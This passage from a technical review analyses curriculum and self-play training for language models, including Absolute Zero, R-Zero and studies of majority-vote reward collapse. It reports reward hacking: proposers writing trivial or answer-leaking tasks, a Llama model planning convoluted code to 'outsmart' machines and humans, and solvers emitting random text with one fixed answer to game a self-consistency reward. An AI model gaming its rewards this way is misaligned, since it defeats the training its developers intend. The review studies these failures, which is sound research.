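| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Selection by p(1 − p) | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

The first four methods were supposed to find levels where the solver had much to gain, but mostly stored levels it could already solve. The result was again a curriculum of easy tasks, even though no proposer was learning to generate them.

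Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the solver's value function is the cause, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its return well. To see how this could happen in a simplified case, suppose success earns 1 at the end of an attempt, there is no discounting, λ is 1, and the value function predicts the same return v throughout. Positive value loss is then 1 − v after a success and 0 after a failure, so it averages p(1 − v), where p is the success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo is 1 − v on any level the solver has ever solved.

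| True success probability p | Positive value loss if v = p | Positive value loss if v = 0.7 | Maximum Monte Carlo if v = p | Maximum Monte Carlo if v = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the solver solves a level with probability p and the value predictions are accurate, positive value loss equals p(1 − p), and maximum Monte Carlo equals the true regret, 1 − p. If the value function cannot distinguish levels and predicts 0.7 for all of them, positive value loss is highest on the levels the solver always solves, and maximum Monte Carlo is the same for every level the solver has solved at least once.

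### Sampling by p(1 − p)

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, *Sampling for Learnability* (SFL), measures the solver's success rate, p, directly. At regular intervals, the current solver attempts thousands of random levels, and SFL stores those with the highest p(1 − p). In JaxNav, it kept the top 100 of 5,000. The solver then trains on the stored levels, mixed with random ones in some environments, until the next round.

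Selecting levels by learnability produces a buffer with high learnability, so solvers need to be tested on other levels. The researchers sampled 10,000 random solvable levels and had each solver attempt every level ten times. They then reran each solver on the levels where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first ten attempts would not count against it.

In single-robot JaxNav, every method had similar average success across all levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels. With several robots, SFL also beat the older methods, which had done no better than training on random levels. In Minigrid, the family of maze environments used to test PAIRED, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, and SFL did better only on each solver's worst levels. That advantage disappeared when the mazes had half as many walls.

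SFL uses extra computation to measure levels. In single-robot JaxNav, the researchers compensated by giving SFL fewer training updates, so that it took as long as ACCEL. Their simulator was very fast, and the extra computation would matter more in a slow one.

Rutherford and colleagues also tested exact regret in place of the estimates. On a solvable level where success is worth 1, regret is 1 − p. Selecting only from solvable levels by this score matched SFL in single-robot JaxNav, so the older methods' poor performance came from their estimates, at least in that environment. When the researchers allowed unsolvable levels back in, the score performed badly because it favoured them. SFL does not need to exclude unsolvable levels, because p(1 − p) is zero on them.

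However, SFL does not solve the problem of irreducible regret. Guessing in a T-maze gives the maze the maximum learnability of 0.25, as it did for the question about a digit of pi. The hidden levers are less of a problem, because a success rate of 1 in 64 gives a learnability of only about 0.015.

### Regret and learnability since 2025

Later work is divided between the two approaches. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts p(1 − p), citing Rutherford and colleagues' findings. *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret as the objective and proposes a new way to approximate it. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) still describes regret scoring as a way to find levels at the frontier of a solver's abilities.

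Monette and colleagues extend learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes. Learnability, p(1 − p), is the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1, so they score each level by the variance of the solver's returns. Their method outperformed earlier ones in two of three environments. Their proof of convergence applies to regret but not to this score, because a solver that maximises its return does not directly oppose a teacher that maximises variance.

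*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* agrees that the older scores favour levels with high success rates, but it argues for a better regret estimate instead of p(1 − p), which takes many attempts per level to measure. The agreement is not fully independent, since three of its four authors also worked on *No Regrets*. Its estimate, *maximised negative advantage*, builds on a lower bound that holds when the environment is deterministic and the value function V is accurate:

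regret ≥ maxₙ [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)] − V(s₀)

The bracket adds the rewards collected before step n to the return that the solver's value function predicts from the current state, sₙ. If the solver reaches a promising state, the best policy could reach it too and do at least as well from there. The score is therefore high when the solver comes close to success and then fails. But an overly optimistic value function could also give an impossible level a high score, so the method assigns zero to any level the solver has never solved. This also excludes some levels that are solvable but still too hard.

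The same paper argues against relying on random levels. In its example, a maze may contain a key and a locked door, but a random layout rarely puts the door across the only route to the goal, so few levels require the key. Random search also finds fewer useful levels as the environment grows. The paper returns to a learned proposer, DEGen, which builds each part of the maze just before the solver sees it. The proposer can therefore receive reward throughout the episode, which eases the difficulty Mediratta and colleagues identified in PAIRED. DEGen matched or exceeded the selection methods in small environments and did substantially better in large ones.

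## A language model that writes and solves its own code problems

A language model can write any program, whereas a maze proposer can only arrange the walls, doors and keys that its simulator provides. The language model therefore has far more tasks to choose from, but it can also produce useless ones in far more ways. In *Absolute Zero*, a single model writes and solves its own Python tasks, without training on any human-written problems. A Python interpreter checks the tasks and marks the answers. Several later systems reuse *Absolute Zero*'s reward or compare against it as a baseline.

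### Three kinds of question about a program

Every task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | The value that Python returns |
| Abduction | Program and output | Input | Any input that gives this output |
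| Induction | Half of a set of input–output pairs, and a message | Program | Right outputs for the hidden pairs too |

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a new program and one input, and Python calculates the output. For induction, the proposer receives an existing program and writes ten inputs for it and a message to help the solver. Hiding some of the resulting input-output pairs from the solver discourages it from simply listing the answers it has seen.

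The proposer's instructions forbid putting the code in the message, but Zhao and colleagues do not check what the message contains. In one of their examples, the message gives the whole rule: sort the list, multiply each element by a number that depends on its position, and add up the results. The solver then only has to translate the rule into Python.

### One task through the loop

The paper's appendix contains a function that takes a list and a number k. It returns the length of the longest unbroken stretch of the list with at most k different values. The input is the list [1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1] with k = 2. As a deduction task, it would go through the loop as follows, with an invented solve rate:

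1. The model receives six earlier deduction tasks as examples, along with an instruction to write something different that needs several steps of reasoning. It writes the function and the input.
2. Python runs the function and gets 4. The system checks that the program returns a value without an error, uses no forbidden modules and gives the same value on a second call. The task then enters a *buffer*, a growing store of valid tasks.
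3. The same model, now acting as the solver, tries eight times to predict the output. If two attempts give 4, the solve rate is 0.25 and the proposal earns 0.75.
4. The model answers the task once more for its own training as a solver.
5. The system updates the model on both the proposal and the answer.

In an abduction task, the solver would see the function and its output, 4. It could answer with the original input, but [1, 1, 1, 1] with k = 1 would also be correct.

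Zhao and colleagues started the buffer with one program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote 256 seed tasks before training began. From then on, every valid task enters the buffer, whatever reward it earned. The checks therefore filter tasks for validity but not for difficulty, so the solver also trains on tasks that it always or never gets right. If a batch contains too few valid new tasks, the system fills the rest with old ones.

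The list of forbidden modules includes those for random numbers, dates and cryptographic hashing. The check for repeatable output is fairly weak. It makes both calls inside a single run of Python, so it can miss a program whose output changes only between runs, for example because the output depends on how Python hashes a string. Such checks still matter a great deal. When Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed them from a similar code task in *Survive or Collapse*, accuracy fell almost to zero under every reward they tried.

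A well-formatted wrong answer earns −0.5 instead of 0, and a response with formatting errors earns −1. A proposal counts as correctly formatted only if it produces a valid task, so a program that crashes also earns the proposer −1.

The solver gives only one training answer per task, so the system cannot average over a group of answers as GRPO does, and instead uses the six role-and-task averages described earlier. A correct answer to a trivial task still scores above the solver's average and produces an update, but these updates cancel out over many answers.

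### What the proposer's reward favours

The proposer earns 1 − s, except that it earns nothing when s is 0 or 1. Zhao and colleagues write that this rewards moderately difficult tasks the most. For any single set of eight attempts, though, the reward is highest when the solver succeeds only once. One success earns 0.875, four earn 0.5 and seven earn 0.125. The exception at s = 1 has no effect because 1 − s is already zero there, so only the exception at s = 0 limits how hard the tasks should be.

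The average reward derived earlier, 1 − p − (1 − p)^n, peaks at a lower p as the number of attempts n grows. The next table shows how strong the solver's learning signal is at each peak. This signal is proportional to p(1 − p), because *Absolute Zero* divides by a standard deviation that is the same for every task of a given type. All figures in this subsection are this report's own calculations.

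| Attempts per task | Most rewarding p | Learning signal there, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 93% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 76% |
| 16 | 0.17 | 56% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 24% |

As the number of attempts grows, the reward approaches the pure-failure reward for every task the solver has any chance of solving. The choice of eight attempts is therefore part of the reward's design, although it looks like a decision about how much compute to use.

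The penalty for invalid programs, however, can favor easy tasks. At the best difficulty, a valid task earns an average reward of about 0.65. An easy program that reliably passes the checks, and that the solver gets right 90% of the time, earns 0.10. Harder programs have to pass the checks at least two-thirds of the time to earn more than the easy one. If they crash more often, a model that still writes many faulty programs could do better with simple tasks for a while.

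Other systems use differently shaped rewards. A direct measure of variance is s(1 − s), multiplied by 4 here so that its maximum is 1. A triangular reward, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, falls in a straight line on either side of 0.5. *Self-Questioning Language Models* uses a hard window, in which the proposer earns 0 if all the solver's answers match or none do, and 1 otherwise. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, use a bell curve:

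exp(−(variance − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The variance is that of the solver's right-or-wrong results, so the reward is highest when half the attempts succeed. The next table gives the average reward from eight attempts under each rule, treating the window as a test of right and wrong answers:

| True success probability p | 1 − s, with zeros | 4s(1 − s) | Triangle | Window | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
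| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Of the five rewards, only the *Absolute Zero* reward treats easy and hard tasks differently. A task the solver gets right 90% of the time earns about 15% of the maximum average reward, compared with 36% under the variance rule and 57% under the window, so the *Absolute Zero* reward discourages easy tasks most strongly. However, it barely distinguishes a task with a 10% success rate from one with a 50% success rate, although the second gives the solver nearly three times the learning signal.

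The window has the opposite weakness. It excludes the extremes but is almost flat between 0.25 and 0.75, so it hardly guides the proposer there. The bell curve has a more elaborate formula than the variance but gives almost the same averages.

None of these rules can detect guessing, as with the question about a digit of pi. If a program scrambles its input with long arithmetic and returns the remainder after division by four, a guess is right about a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate that earns the proposer the highest reward in *Absolute Zero*. Banning the hashing modules removes the easiest way to write such a task, but the proposer could still write one with ordinary arithmetic.

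### Results on other people's problems

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems. The main result, from 2025, concerns a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters that its developers had specialised for code:

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Coding average | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics average | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Overall average | 40.2 | 50.4 |

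The paper gives the overall gain as 10.2 points in one place and 10.5 in another, and the printed averages fit the lower figure. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had practised only on code. Some of the individual tests are small. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so the rise from 6.7% to 20% amounts to four more correct answers.

The overall score was 1.8 points above that of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5, not the coding version. When *Absolute Zero* also started from the ordinary version, it scored 46.8, against 48.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, so self-made tasks did slightly worse than curated ones in this comparison.

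Larger models gained more. The coding versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker starting model, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on 8,500 human-written maths problems.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examined whether the trained models can solve problems that the originals could not. It used *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The trained models did better when k was small. The originals did slightly better when k was large, but that difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

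Chae and colleagues also offer a proof that this kind of training cannot find a solution to which the original model assigned zero probability. The proof has little bearing on real language models, which assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text. If a solution is merely very unlikely, the proof limits the growth of its probability to a constant factor per update, but this growth can compound over hundreds of updates.

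### How much the proposer's training matters

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, starting from the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 39.8 before training:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Training only the solver | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No past tasks as examples | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
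| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

Training only the solver (the table's second row) produced 5.6 of the full system's 7 points of improvement. In that version, the model still wrote its own tasks, and its proposals still changed because both roles share the same weights, but it received no reward for proposing well. This result suggests that not all the components are essential, although Zhao and colleagues call them all essential in the table's caption. Showing the proposer varied past examples made more difference than rewarding it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other when the model learns both.

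How much it helps to train the proposer also varies between experiments. When *CompassPlay* reran the comparison with the coding model, training the proposer added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in mathematics. Repeated runs of the full system had a standard deviation of about one point in mathematics.

In other systems, training the proposer made a larger difference. *ANCORA* (2026), which also uses one set of weights for both roles, removed the proposer's part of the update. Performance stopped improving by step 300 and was 14.4 points below the full system at step 499, based on one run of each. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reports a consistent drop across models and benchmarks when the proposer is frozen. In *SPICE*, where the proposer writes questions from documents that the solver cannot see, the solver improved more slowly with a fixed proposer. One possible reason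 for the small effect in *Absolute Zero* is that its varied examples and three task types already supply much of the variety that a trained proposer would otherwise find, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

Chae and colleagues tested the shape of the reward more directly. They kept the *Absolute Zero* code but replaced the proposer's reward with the triangular one, which peaks at a solve rate of 0.5. This rate is the most informative in theory, and the system R-Zero had used such a reward successfully. In *Absolute Zero*, however, the change had little effect on the model's entropy and lowered final validation accuracy by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains probably came from its other components.

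The difference is small and comes from one framework, so it does not show that harder tasks are better. But the advantage of a target at exactly 0.5 seems modest at best. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) found an even smaller difference in the other direction. A bell-shaped reward centred on 0.5 scored 35.72%, while several straight-line rewards scored 0.2 to 0.3 points less.

The exact target success rate may matter so little partly because the learning signal changes slowly around its peak. Lowering the success rate from 0.5 to 0.26 reduces the signal by about a quarter, and the proposer can only roughly control that rate. What the solver learns from a task may matter more than whether it succeeds a quarter or half of the time.

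### Proposals that went wrong

An appendix to *Absolute Zero* describes ideas that did not help, some of which produced degenerate tasks. In one, Zhao and colleagues tried to build harder programs out of earlier ones. Half the time, they told the proposer to write a program f that used between one and three stored programs, such as g. They expected the tasks to grow more complex as the stored programs did. The proposer often wrote an f that just returned the result of g, so that f(g(x)) = g(x), which met the requirement but made the task no harder. The researchers suggest penalising such programs but did not test this.

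*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Absolute Zero* as evidence that proposers tend to write trivial problems of the form f(x) = x. However, *Absolute Zero* reports that kind of shortcut only in the experiment with combined programs, not as a general tendency of the main system.

Some proposed programs declared global variables that gave away the correct answer, and comments sometimes explained what the code did. Removing either the variables or the comments made performance worse. Zhao and colleagues think the comments acted as hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. They also argue that a solver can learn from reasoning towards an answer that is already visible. In the final system, they stripped comments and global variables from the seed programs but left later programs unchanged.

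The reward partly discourages leaks, because the proposer gets no reward for a task that every attempt solves. But leaked tasks can still enter training, since the buffer accepts any valid program. The proposer also still gets a reward for a leak that the solver sometimes fails to use.

Choosing past examples mainly from recent tasks led to a potential collapse, so the final system draws them evenly from the whole buffer. The paper does not explain the collapse, but a feedback loop is plausible, because if the proposer is given only its latest programs, any pattern in them can shape the next ones. Starting the buffer with problems from the programming site LeetCode raised coding scores early on, but they levelled off at about the same point as without those problems, and mathematics scores were lower.

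Zhao and colleagues also added rewards for complex code and for programs or answers unlike earlier ones. The diversity rewards made no significant difference. Complexity and diversity had both risen in the main system without these rewards, which may have limited how much further the rewards could increase them.

Higher complexity can come from needlessly convoluted code as well as from difficult algorithms. Both lower the solve rate, so the reward does not distinguish between the two. On average, the proposer's programs were slightly more convoluted than equivalent programs the solver wrote for induction tasks. In what the paper calls an "uh-oh moment", the Llama-based model explicitly planned a "ludicrous and convoluted" function to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

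Another example in the appendix shows that an elaborate program can pose a simple task. The proposer describes the task as one that needs deep reasoning, in which a function rebuilds a matrix from a jumbled list. The function has nested loops, a zigzag pattern and a final step that its comments describe as a possible test for prime numbers. But the final step changes nothing, and the function uses only the length of the list, never its contents. Any list of 20 items would be a correct answer to the abduction task for the output shown, so the solver has to work out the length but does not have to reconstruct anything.

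### Harder tasks, but not necessarily more to learn

The proposer does not seem to drift towards easy problems. Chae and colleagues collected 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had both the trained 7-billion-parameter coding model and its original version attempt each one eight times. Tasks from later stages had lower solve rates. The same two models attempted every task, so the decline reflects the tasks rather than a change in the solver.

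It is less certain whether the tasks also stay varied. Zhao and colleagues measured how many edits separated each new program from the examples in its prompt, and how rare its answer was among earlier answers. Both measures rose, but the number of edits may have risen partly because longer programs have more parts to edit.

Chae and colleagues found that the model's entropy fell during training in both roles but stayed higher in the proposer role. Entropy fell more slowly when the proposer received no updates. *ANCORA* reports a similar drop over a longer run, in which proposer entropy fell from 1.443 to 0.232 in 2,245 steps while the model kept producing valid tasks. These findings are consistent with the rise in program diversity, because a model with lower entropy can still produce different programs if each prompt contains different examples.

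Liu, Qi and colleagues tried to measure how much a model could learn from the proposed tasks. They used *epiplexity*, an estimate of how much reusable structure a model with limited capacity can find in a dataset. They trained a model on the tasks and added up how much its predictions of each piece of text improved between the text's first appearance and the end of training. Text that is predictable from the start scores low, and so does random text, because training never makes it predictable.

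In tasks built the same way as in *Absolute Zero*, induction contained much more learnable information than deduction or abduction, which fits the drop in performance that Zhao and colleagues saw without induction tasks. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information swung widely instead of rising. Liu, Qi and colleagues also report that the solver got worse and the proposer's problems fell into fewer patterns. They describe their experiments as small and diagnostic, and caution that their measure of learnable information is new, not yet widely validated, and may count structure that does not help with the tasks people care about.

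## What happens when no one can check the answers

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues used Python to get the correct answers, but a maths question written in words has no such verifier, and the proposer's own answer may be wrong. Two systems from 2025 instead have the solver answer each question several times and use its most common answer as the label, the answer that training treats as correct.

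### Letting the solver vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model, a proposer and a solver, and train them in turn. Each round has three steps:

1. The proposer writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times without learning from them. The proposer's reward depends on how far the ten answers agree.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 new questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the system keeps a question only if three to seven of the answers match the most common one.
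3. The solver trains on the questions that remain. An answer earns 1 if it matches the majority answer from step 2, and 0 otherwise.

The proposer is also told to give a final answer to each question, but neither reward uses it. *Self-Questioning Language Models* explains why a designer might ignore this answer. Both roles come from the same model, so the proposer is as likely to be wrong as the solver. That system uses one set of weights for both roles and takes four answers per question. It relies on the vote for arithmetic and algebra, and on unit tests for programming.

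### What the vote share pays for

Let m be the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. Before any penalties, R-Zero's proposer earns

1 − 2|m − 1/2|

This is the triangular reward from the previous section, with m in place of the solve rate s. The substitution matters because s counts correct answers and m counts only matching ones. Here is what the proposer would earn for five invented questions:

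| Question | The solver's ten answers | m | Reward | What the solver learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and suitably hard | 5 right, 5 different wrong ones | 0.5 | 1 | The right answer |
| Ambiguous, with two readings | 5 for one reading, 4 for the other, 1 slip | 0.5 | 1 | Whichever reading won |
| Clear, but with a tempting mistake | 5 with the same mistake, 3 right, 2 others | 0.5 | 1 | The mistake |
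| Clear, but the solver is always wrong in the same way | 10 identical wrong answers | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Meaningless | 10 different answers | 0.1 | 0.2 | Nothing |

The first three questions all earn the maximum reward and pass the filter. Huang and colleagues describe the filter as quality control, since very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed. The filter removes the meaningless question in the last row, but it cannot remove a question with two plausible readings, because the solver's answers to it look like answers to a good question.

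The majority-vote label can also be no better than chance where the proposer's reward is highest, if the solver's errors coincide. Suppose each attempt gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer otherwise. The proposer's reward tends to be highest at p = 0.5. With ten attempts and ties broken at random, the majority is right about 73% of the time at p = 0.6, 50% at p = 0.5 and 27% at p = 0.4. Training on these labels then tends to raise p if it is above 0.5 and lower it if it is below. If the wrong answers are scattered, the vote is much more accurate, because the right answer can win with a small share of the attempts.

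Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a theorem that relates how much the solver can still learn from a question to the variance of its reward. But the solver is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, which may be wrong. The theorem therefore describes how far the solver could still move towards that answer.

Nothing in m discourages the proposer from writing the same good question over and over. R-Zero therefore groups similar questions within each batch and subtracts the group's share of the batch from the reward, with a floor of zero:

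reward = max(0, 1 − 2|m − 1/2| − group size / batch size)

If near-copies of one question make up a quarter of the batch, each copy incurs a penalty of 0.25. The system measures similarity with BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences, so a proposer could still avoid the penalty by rewording a question. Removing the penalty lowered the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 49.07 to 45.76. Removing the filter lowered the maths score to 47.35 and the general reasoning score from 31.15 to 26.69.

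### Better scores from worse labels

R-Zero improved all four models that Huang and colleagues tested for three rounds. These are averages over seven maths benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Solver trained with an untrained proposer | Full R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

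(Elsewhere the paper gives the first model's final score as 49.07, which yields the 6.49-point gain reported in its abstract.) Training the proposer accounted for at least two-thirds of the improvement in three of the models, but only about a third in Qwen3-8B.

Meanwhile, the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues checked them twice for Qwen3-4B, using GPT-4o on 200 questions from each of three rounds and Gemini on a separate sample:

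| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | not checked |
| Correct labels, according to Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| Average maths score | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

The two checks give different levels, and neither model is a perfect answer key, but both show a steep decline. One cause is that the questions became harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's.

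Bad labels do not fully explain why the score fell in round 4. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while Qwen3-4B was still improving with 49% correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases. When one model played both roles, it did worse. Only 33% of its labels were correct by round 3, and its maths score peaked in round 1.

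It may seem odd that a solver can improve when half its labels are wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning. Part of the explanation may be that training teaches a model to present its answers properly, which does not require correct labels. *Self-Questioning Language Models* tested this by rewarding the solver only for using the right format:

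| Test | Before training | Format reward | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |

The model clearly learned something about multiplication from the vote, but on linear equations the format reward alone produced 11 of the 16 points of improvement. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best test scores from 100 training steps, averaged over three runs. With a proposer that never learned, the model trained on the vote still scored 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on equations.

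One of that paper's examples shows how a wrong label could arise. By step 20, the proposer had progressed to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The solver worked out that the division gives roughly 3.69, kept only the 3 and answered 235. If most attempts took the same shortcut, the vote would reward that answer. The paper warns that a model may reinforce a systematic error in this way, with nothing to correct it.

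### Agreement is easier than being right

Majority voting can fail even when people write the questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on fixed collections of problems, without a proposer. The model answered each problem 32 times and received a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the majority. This is a *self-consistency reward*, because it depends only on agreement among the model's own attempts.

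At first, training without the correct answers worked about as well as ordinary training, which uses them. On two of the three problem collections, its best scores on separate test problems matched those from ordinary training. On the third, a set of 17,398 competition-style problems, its score peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what ordinary training eventually achieved. It then collapsed, while the score from ordinary training continued to improve.

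The self-consistency reward jumped just as test accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy for the reward they used. If every attempt at a problem ends in the same answer, every attempt matches the majority. A model can also produce matching answers by learning mathematics, but that is harder.

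Their simplest remedy is to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to identify when performance peaks. This works, but someone still has to check some answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also finds early success followed by collapse, and reports that training on a small dataset prevents the collapse.

R-Zero has a partial safeguard that this experiment lacked. If its solver gave the same answer to everything, m would be 1 for every question, the filter would reject them all, and training would stop. Until then, each update still makes the majority answer more common, whether or not it is correct.

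### The data gate

Pu and colleagues argue that researchers trying to prevent collapse have paid too much attention to rewards. They tested the reward separately from the *data gate*, a filter that determines which proposed tasks may enter training.

In the main task, a 4-billion-parameter model writes Python functions and predicts their output. With the gate on, a program enters training only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any program the system can parse enters. The solver earns either 1 for matching Python's output or a self-consistency reward equal to the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, which the system measures against either Python's output or the output the proposer claimed.

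They repeated the experiment on a twin task that uses a small artificial language with 15 operators. Its expressions always return a single whole number or an error, so their outputs are never ambiguous, and the model has not seen the language before. The table shows final accuracy for all seven configurations:

| Proposer's reference answer | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
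| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Model before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

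On Python, the solver learned in every run with the gate and ended far below its starting point in every run without it. With the gate on, replacing the true output with self-consistency lowered the solver's score by only 4 percentage points.

The runs without a gate collapsed in two ways. In one, solvers rewarded for self-consistency learned to agree on wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, the gap between their reward and their true accuracy was close to 1, so nearly all attempts agreed and nearly all were wrong. The solvers could not recover, because 16 identical answers earn identical rewards and GRPO then produces no update.

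Solvers rewarded for predicting a program's true output failed because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose printed results depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on the random order in which it stores some data. A solver cannot learn to predict an output that changes between runs, even if its answers are graded accurately.

### When true answers make things worse

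Pu and colleagues also found that, without a gate, giving the proposer access to the true output made a self-consistent solver collapse sooner. They call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. Their explanation is that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, and the solver's attempts at these quickly converge on the same answer. Once the attempts agree, the solver receives the self-consistency reward even if the answer is wrong.

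The faster collapse is an observation, but the explanation is a conjecture, and other results in the paper do not fit it well. The same pair of rewards was stable with the gate on, even though the gate admits only clean programs. Elsewhere the paper argues that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which suggests the opposite. On the twin task, the solver ended with a higher score when its proposer had true answers, 0.38 compared with 0.18. Both Python runs finished near zero, so the paradox concerns only how quickly they collapsed.

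### Loosening the gate

A real filter will make some mistakes, so Pu and colleagues tested how many a system can tolerate. They let in a fraction ε of the programs that failed the check, using self-consistency for the solver and the proposer's own claims for the proposer.

Letting in 5% of the failures raised the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44 on the training tasks. Accuracy on separate Python output problems hardly changed, going from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at ε = 0.2 but fell to 0.004 at ε = 0.4, so a developer who watched only the test score would have had little warning of the drop.

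A broader test score would have hidden the problem for even longer. At ε = 0.4, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, but its average score over a mixture of tasks was 0.329, slightly above the starting value of 0.313. The average fell below that value only at ε = 0.7.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of failures. Accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, then fell to 0.42 by step 450, compared with 0.67 in the strict run. Strangely, this did more damage than letting in 5% from the start. The difference may be due to chance variation between runs, in which case the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

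A strict gate also has a drawback. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the old tasks. Loosening the gate did not help. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage mainly to the limited range of difficulty that suits the solver, and suggest adding tasks from outside.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

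The paper's central claim is that a strict gate is enough to keep self-play stable, and that no reward is enough without one. Its Python results support both parts of the claim, but the twin-task results contradict the second. Without a gate, solvers rewarded using true answers stayed close to their starting score of 0.53, finishing at 0.50 and 0.58, while those with a self-consistency reward collapsed to 0.38 and 0.18.

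Pu and colleagues acknowledge this result and reply that an interpreter with unambiguous outputs already makes the gate unnecessary. That is reasonable for solvers with true answers, but the self-consistent solvers used the same interpreter and still collapsed. Unambiguous outputs therefore cannot replace the gate for every reward. Either a gate or true answers prevented collapse on the twin task, but true answers were not enough on Python because some programs had no stable answer to check.

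Shafayat and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on the first half of the claim. Their competition problems came from a curated collection with known answers, which is about as strict as a gate can be, yet training with a self-consistency reward still led to collapse. The results may differ because of how long training lasted. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps with 128 solver answers per step, or about 90,000 answers. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the decline began after 400 steps at the earliest, with 512 answers per step, or about 205,000 answers. Pu and colleagues also penalized drift from the original model ten times as strongly. Their gated runs may have been stable or may have ended too soon to show the problem.

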